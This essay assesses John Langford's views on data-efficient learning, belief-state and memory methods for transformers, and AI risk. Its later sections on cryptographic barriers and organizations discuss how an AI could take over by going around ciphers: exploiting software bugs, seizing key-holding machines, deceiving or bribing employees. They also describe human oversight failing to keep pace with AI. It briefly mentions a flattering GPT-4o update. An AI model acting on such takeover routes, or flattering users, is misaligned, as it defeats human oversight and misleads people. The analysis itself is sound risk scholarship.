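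BabyLM has also tried two remedies that come up in Langford's post: interaction and input from other senses. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no entry that learned from a teacher model's feedback beat the best text-only entries, and no entry that used images beat the organizers' baselines. This is weak evidence against either remedy, since the 2025 contest had only four participants in the interaction track and one in the image track.

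Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that the sample efficiency of training the largest models has improved much in recent years, and thinks developers have mostly broadened and improved the data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. These estimates do not contradict Patel's view, because a model can need less computation without needing less text.

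### The spider and the squirrel

The second gap Langford identifies is in model size. The Portia spider can plan a route to its prey and follow it for as long as an hour. He represents its neural connections with 100 million numbers and estimates that a modest processor could run them in real time. He asks whether anyone can build a model of that size that navigates and acts in the real world, and says it is unclear whether a model of any size can do so.

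The estimate assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and applies a simple function to the sum. If real neurons do more, the estimate understates the computing power of the spider's brain. Langford also recognizes that the example is weak evidence about language. Unlike a spider, a language model has to store facts about the world's history. His nearest linguistic example is Alex, a grey parrot that used a modest vocabulary with a brain a hundredth the weight of a human's, but he concedes that Alex's abilities were too limited to be conclusive.

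The third gap is in long-term memory and planning. Between burying a nut and digging it up, a squirrel takes in what would be billions of visual tokens for a transformer. It finds the nut using a much smaller memory, clearly without keeping all those tokens available for inspection. Much of Langford's recent research tries to make neural networks do the same.

### Training a compact memory

He had worked on a version of this problem in reinforcement learning for years. A robot's camera may deliver a million pixels when only a few facts matter for what the robot should do. In 2019 Du, Langford and colleagues showed how to recover hidden states by predicting the previous state and action from each observation, then grouping observations that give the same prediction. In 2022 Lamb, Langford and colleagues isolated the control-endogenous state, the part of the world that the agent's actions can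 affect. Their network takes observations from two moments and predicts the first action taken between them. A television flickering in the background doesn't help with that prediction, so the network can discard it.

For text, the corresponding object is a belief state: a summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future. A transformer can look back at any earlier token, so ordinary training puts no pressure on it to form such a summary. Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, a paper with Langford as last author, added that pressure with a second encoder that reads backward from the end. Given the start of a text (the prefix) and its end (the suffix), the model predicts the token after the prefix and the token before the suffix:

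loss = −log P(next token | F(prefix), B(suffix)) − log P(previous token | F(prefix), B(suffix))

F and B are the forward and backward encodings. In "the dog chased a red ball", the model should predict "chased" and "a" from the prefix "the dog" and the suffix "red ball". When the suffix is empty, the model must predict the last token from F(prefix) alone, then the token before it, and so on back to the prefix. If all these predictions are right, F(prefix) contains all the information the prefix gives about the rest of the text, so it is a belief state.

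Hu and colleagues tested planning with star graphs, which have several arms leading out from a central node. The model gets a list of the connections, along with the center and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write out the path between them. Only the first step is hard, because every later node has a single way onward. A transformer trained to predict the next token soon learns to follow the connections but not which arm to enter, so it succeeds half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. The researchers proved that learning the right first step after that is at least as hard as learning parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones), which is notoriously difficult for gradient-based training. The Belief State Transformer solved all three kinds of graph they tried, and did so with an empty suffix, so the forward encoding must have contained the plan. Removing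 either the backward encoder or the previous-token prediction reduced the model to guessing again.

The method also trained slowly, at about a fifteenth of an ordinary transformer's speed in the original version and about a quarter in an improved one. The evidence beyond puzzles was small in scale. When an 80-million-parameter model filled in the middles of children's stories, a GPT-4 judge preferred its version to one from a standard method 64% of the time, with a confidence interval from 54% to 74%.

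Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, again with Langford as last author, present a method that needs less computation. They train a small extra network to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. Training to reduce the prediction error also adjusts the transformer itself, so that its next state becomes easier to predict. If both the token and the state predictions are exact, one can start from a single state, predict a token, use it to update the state, and repeat to the end of the text, so the starting state is a belief state. After training, the transformer can run without the extra network.

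The table compares this with ordinary next-token training and multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several tokens ahead. "Horizon" is how many steps ahead the extra training covers.

| Test | Next-token | Multi-token | Next-latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan taxi routes that stay valid despite random detours | 85.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Same continuation after two routes to the same place | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
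| Effective number of dimensions in the internal state | 160.1 | 57.7 | 52.7 |
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles, horizon 1 | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown arithmetic puzzles, horizon 8 | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Average of eight language benchmarks, horizon 2 | 58.82% | 58.69% | 59.21% |

Next-latent prediction also solved nearly all star graphs with seven arms, where the Belief State Transformer began to fail. The benefit on puzzles is large, though multi-token prediction does as well on Countdown when it predicts eight steps ahead.

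On ordinary language, the benefit is 0.39 points for models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and it disappears at horizon 1. Teoh and colleagues argue that their method gets more out of each training sequence, but this result doesn't suggest a reduction in data anywhere near 10,000-fold. The clearer practical gain is that generation is up to 3.3 times faster, because the small network can draft several tokens for the transformer to check at once.

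In *MEMENTO* (2026), Kontonis, Zeng and eight colleagues, including Langford, took larger models that already reason well and trained them to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, a "memento", after each. The software then deletes the block from the model's working memory, and the model continues from its summaries. In the training data, an average block of 1,150 tokens is reduced to a summary of 194.

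On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 72.6%, while its peak memory use fell by about half. About one percentage point of the accuracy loss came from the retraining, since a control model trained on the same reasoning without summaries scored 74.1%. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell further, from 66.8% to 57.3%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 64.9%.

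In one experiment, the researchers kept the text of the summaries and changed only the internal states stored with it. The model normally computes these states while the full block is still visible. When the researchers recomputed them from the summaries alone, accuracy on the 2024 AIME dropped from 66.1% to 50.8%. The stored states had been carrying information that the summaries left out.

### The forecasts and the agents of 2026

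In *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, his 2023 post on GPT-4, Langford expected that mastering memory, skill formation, information gathering and optimized decision making would require "substantial shifts in core algorithms/representations". Today's agents search the web, use tools and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still rest largely on transformers, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, the three ingredients he had identified in GPT-4. Developers have greatly expanded the reinforcement learning and now often reward checkable results instead of human approval. That looks more like a new use of known parts than a substantial shift, though one could call it that. Langford was too pessimistic about what the existing approach could achieve in information gathering and much of decision making.

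Langford's view has held up better on memory and skill formation. Many agents keep their long-term memory in separate software, so they can read old notes, but their networks usually don't change after training. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) describes two such memory systems. Mem0 stores single facts about a user and adds, updates or deletes them, while LangMem sorts memories into types and replaces those that later ones contradict. Agents' skills come mostly from their developers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel described companies that build practice environments to teach models to use a browser or Excel, and argued that this work would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job.

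In his later Headroom post, Langford says that people who add memory and planning tools to a model tacitly acknowledge the limits of its architecture. In machine vision and speech recognition, training one system end to end was harder but gave better results, and he thinks this pattern "may repeat".

The MEMENTO experiment gives him some support, because a tool that passes only written notes from one call to the next loses whatever else the internal states would have carried. But the model in the experiment had learned to rely on those states, and one trained from the start to work from written notes might lose much less than 15 points. A fair test would compare the two designs using the same base model, data and computing budget on tasks that last for weeks. Notes also have advantages that accuracy scores don't measure, since a user can read and correct them, and they still work when the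 developer replaces the model.

None of this weakens the existence proof, which shows that better systems are possible, not that the present approach will stall. A migrating bird crosses an ocean on a few grams of fat, which proves that flight can be far more efficient than an airliner's, yet airliners cross oceans every day. Similarly, a model that needs 10,000 times as much data as a child can still become extremely capable if its developers can get the data, and agents with clumsy memories can do valuable work. The inefficiency matters most in the areas Langford lists, where nobody can collect enough examples.

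### How a field picks its directions

Langford's deeper worry is that researchers settle on one architecture too early. His example is speech recognition, which relied on hidden Markov models for decades before deep learning displaced them. He recognized that change early, calling the year's results "a significant capability breakout", a rare event in research, in *Deep Learning 2012*. In an earlier post he had complained that Ping Li struggled to publish evidence that boosted decision trees could beat deep belief networks on some hard image tasks, and he urged reviewers to value what works. He oversaw such reviewing himself as program co-chair of ICML in 2012. In 2014 another leading conference, NIPS, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 26% of them. Langford argued in a blog post that the problem was worse than this figure suggests. In half of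 the disagreements, or 13% of the papers, the first committee accepted a paper that the second rejected. Since the conference accepted only about 22% of papers, a second review would have rejected about 60% of the accepted ones, compared with 78% if the second decision were random.

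## Langford's view of the dangers of AI

Langford set out his views on the dangers of AI in *An AI Miracle Malcontent*, the 2023 post in which he also predicted that AI would need new core algorithms. He does not appear to have published anything on the subject since, and his 2025 post, *Headroom for AI development*, does not discuss risk. His arguments are short, and most respond to GPT-4.

### The "ghost of the internet"

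GPT-4 changed Langford's mind. He had thought of language models as "really good autocomplete", and he now saw a dialog agent that could reason over a significant range of subjects. But he disliked calling this a miracle, because people who accept one miracle expect more and have no way to work out what comes next. So he tried to explain it with three ingredients:

1. **Predicting the next word of a vast amount of text.** Langford considers language the best expression of conscious thought, so the text contains a great deal about the world.
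2. **A large, deep transformer.** It can look up relevant earlier words, and its many layers help it form useful abstractions, because these reduce prediction errors.
3. **A small amount of reinforcement learning.** This turns a text predictor into an agent that answers questions. Langford credits it with making responses two to three orders of magnitude better.

Langford called GPT-4 something like the "ghost of the internet". It answers a question roughly as the best available forum would, but in seconds. He found it fairly solid on medicine, which people discuss constantly, but sketchy on fan-made designs for the game BattleTech. He did not trust it with mathematics.

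The phrase is an incomplete description of models, because they have also solved open mathematical problems, whose answers nobody had posted on a forum. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Google's Gemini resolved several open problems posed by Paul Erdős, an OpenAI model resolved another, the unit distance conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 resolved the Jacobian conjecture.

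Reinforcement learning, Langford's third ingredient, helps explain how, because it can reward a correct program or proof that nobody has written before. He had described it mainly as a way to "awaken" what a model had already absorbed.

### Extinction within several years

Langford was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for decades. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth will most likely die. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

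Langford doubted that AI would kill everyone in "the next several years". GPT-4 had so many limitations that he could not imagine how it would happen. He also expected that killing everyone would be suicidal for an AI. He described GPT-4 as using the internet's "borrowed intelligence", without which it would have no interesting abilities.

The forecast has held so far, but this is weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which was about what happens once superhuman AI exists and gave no date. GPT-4's limitations were a good reason to think superhuman AI did not exist in 2023, but later models have fewer of them.

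The point about suicide is the best of the three. AI needs people to make chips, run power stations and do repairs, so to keep running, it would have to keep those people alive until robots could replace them. But this restrains only an AI that plans ahead and aims to survive. It wouldn't stop a system that pursues a task recklessly, or a person who uses AI to design a pathogen.

The "borrowed intelligence" argument is weaker. A trained model keeps what it has learned in its parameters and can work without an internet connection, much as a graduate can work without textbooks. Learning from human text also does not limit a model to human ability. Yudkowsky has argued that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can easily multiply two huge prime numbers and post the product followed by the primes, but a model that reliably predicted the primes would have to factor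 the product. Training rewards such an ability if it appears, but it may not appear.

### Drones

Langford saw a "credible possibility" that drone warfare would become "ultralethal" in the medium term. The war in Ukraine was already heading that way, and the advances still needed did not seem outlandish to him. He recommended developing counter-drone technology and limiting the use of drones, as countries do with other weapons.

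This warning has held up well. In early 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior member of Ukraine's parliament, estimated that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Human pilots flew most of those drones, so the figure reflects the effect of cheap aircraft more than that of AI. But jamming can cut a pilot's radio link, which gives armies a reason to let drones finish their attacks without a pilot.

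That also makes limits hard to enforce. An inspector can count missiles, but whether a drone chooses its own targets depends on software that its owner can change in minutes. Defenses against drones don't require an enemy's agreement, so they are the more dependable part of Langford's advice.

### Competition and jobs

In the longer term, Langford thinks competition will keep AI advancing. He cites a 1993 essay by the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued that automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country banning it would only let others develop it first. If Vinge is right, the worldwide halt Yudkowsky proposes would fail.

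AI companies use similar reasoning. In a joint statement about their models' discoveries in cryptography, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. Both companies have an obvious interest in this conclusion. Governments have held back some technologies, such as human cloning, though cloning promised far less money and military power. Since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, governments could at least try to enforce a halt to large training runs by controlling the supply of chips. Competition makes a halt difficult, but "inevitability", Langford's word for Vinge's argument, is too strong.

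Langford then imagines a "desolation of jobs in a decade or two", in which AI can do almost all present-day work and most people cannot learn anything else that pays. Economists often reply that earlier machines created new jobs. Langford's daughter counters that children need more and more schooling to become capable members of society. If each wave of automation raises the requirements, many people will eventually be unable to meet them.

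Early evidence on Langford's forecast is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. It is too early to judge the forecast, because neither study covers the AI agents of 2026 and the period he forecast runs until about 2043.

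The best economic objection is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, computing power is limited, so it is most efficient to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave other work to people. People would still have work, but it might not pay enough to live on. Langford says society is unprepared. His models for a good future are *Star Trek* and the novels of Iain Banks, which he admits are far from a working proposal.

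### Do cryptographic barriers hold?

Langford is skeptical that a superintelligence could suddenly take over the world, because "cryptographic barriers are plausibly real, even to a superintelligence". He presumably means that bank transfers, software updates and military orders can require secret keys that even a very clever machine cannot guess.

The arithmetic supports him. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a machine a million times faster would still need about ten million years. An attacker therefore needs a mathematical shortcut, and intelligence helps in finding one.

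In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a shortcut for attacking HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. Its security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would allow an attack, but did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry efficiently. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible, and a second made it work. The project took 60 hours and about $100,000, and the researcher supervising it was not an expert on lattices.

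The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but it would remove much of the efficiency that made HAWK attractive. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, the cryptographer Green (2026) pointed out that the attack extended well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. He finds that concerning because it suggests there is more for AI to find, particularly in newer schemes. He also thinks the timing could hardly be better, since the world is only now choosing replacements for older systems.

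Older, well-studied ciphers have held up better. AES is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The same model made the best attack on a weakened form of AES, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten, 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still impossible in practice because it requires encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1024-bit keys, which are outdated.

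Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that in December US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems were affected or how badly. They said the new US standards for resisting quantum computers were unaffected, and they now plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography by mid-2027, several years early.

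Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, denied that the foundations of cryptography were crumbling. Goldwasser won a Turing Award for work on those foundations and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Both articles predate the companies' joint statement but are compatible with it, because a mathematical weakness can be real and still be far from a usable attack.

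There is some doubt about the replacements too. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on certain structured lattices, a family that underlies much of the new cryptography. According to Goldwasser, threatening deployed systems this way would take quantum computers of "astronomical proportions", and unstructured lattices are unaffected. Anthropic said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

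Langford's premise can hold even if individual schemes are broken, as long as good replacements exist. It would be much harder to defend if P equaled NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A correct key is usually easy to recognize, so a practical algorithm for solving such problems would find it. Whether P equals NP is still unknown. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with its size. The refutation shows that a widely used assumption about hardness can be wrong, but it does not break ciphers by itself, because an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still too slow to be practical, as the known methods of factoring large RSA keys are.

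The barriers are probably real, though less certain than they seemed in 2023. The weaker step in the argument is the inference that strong ciphers would prevent a sudden takeover, because attackers can often go around a cipher. Before it attacked HAWK's mathematics, Mythos Preview had found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, and such errors can let an attacker in even when the algorithm is perfect. An attacker can also take over a computer that already holds the key, or deceive or bribe an employee who has access. In 2026, models from several developers entered real companies' systems during security tests. Those intrusions were far from a world takeover, but cryptography alone would not prevent one that relied on faulty software and gullible people.

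### Organizations as superhuman intelligence

Langford says that as long as the cryptographic barriers hold, the danger to watch for is "excessive concentrations of power without oversight". He is relatively optimistic about this because society already has experience with organizations, which he considers a kind of superhuman intelligence. No individual could design and build an airliner, but a company can. Laws, courts, auditors and elections help keep companies and governments useful to everyone else, and he suggests starting with these methods and improving them.

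The December disclosures are an example of concentrated power. Two companies know of weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, and they are keeping their methods secret. There is some oversight, since they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. Goldwasser welcomes such coordination but adds that modern cryptography owes much of its strength to open research and independent review. Secrecy keeps an attack away from criminals, but it also prevents most experts from checking how serious the problem is.

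However, organizations are made of people and work at human speed. Employees can refuse an order, leak a document or resign, and an auditor can read memos about as fast as executives write them. AI systems may offer none of these safeguards. Mythos Preview took a week to discover its attack on weakened AES, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to verify because they could run it from start to finish. Human oversight may therefore keep up with AI only where people can test results directly instead of having to follow the reasoning.

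*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) raises a more basic problem. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over these roles, that reason weakens, even if no AI rebels. These losses of influence can also reinforce each other. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can spend its profits lobbying for rules that favor it over them.

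This is awkward for Langford, because he expects most jobs to disappear but wants to rely on institutions that may depend on people having jobs. He could reply that people can keep their legal rights after they stop being economically useful. Retired people, for example, still vote, own property and have considerable political influence. But they live in societies that still need most other adults to work, and nobody knows whether such rights would last if almost everyone were economically unnecessary.

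### Defending shared reality

Langford also asks whether generative models will end "consensual reality", the set of facts that people broadly agree on. He thinks the underlying weakness is people's tendency to prefer a consistent viewpoint, even if they need extreme rationalizations to keep it. Language models reflect this tendency back at them, and generated text and video could make it worse. He therefore wants society to "harden and defend objective reality", which he thinks would be worthwhile even without AI.

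The flattering GPT-4o update supports his concern. It also suggests that the mirror is not passive, since training can strengthen the tendency it reflects.

His proposal is hard to assess because he names no specific measures. One possibility is for cameras and publishers to sign their images digitally, so that anyone can check where a picture came from and whether someone has altered it. These signatures would depend on the same cryptography as his argument against a sudden takeover. They could expose a forged news photograph but not a staged scene, and they would do little for viewers who prefer the forgery because it fits their beliefs.
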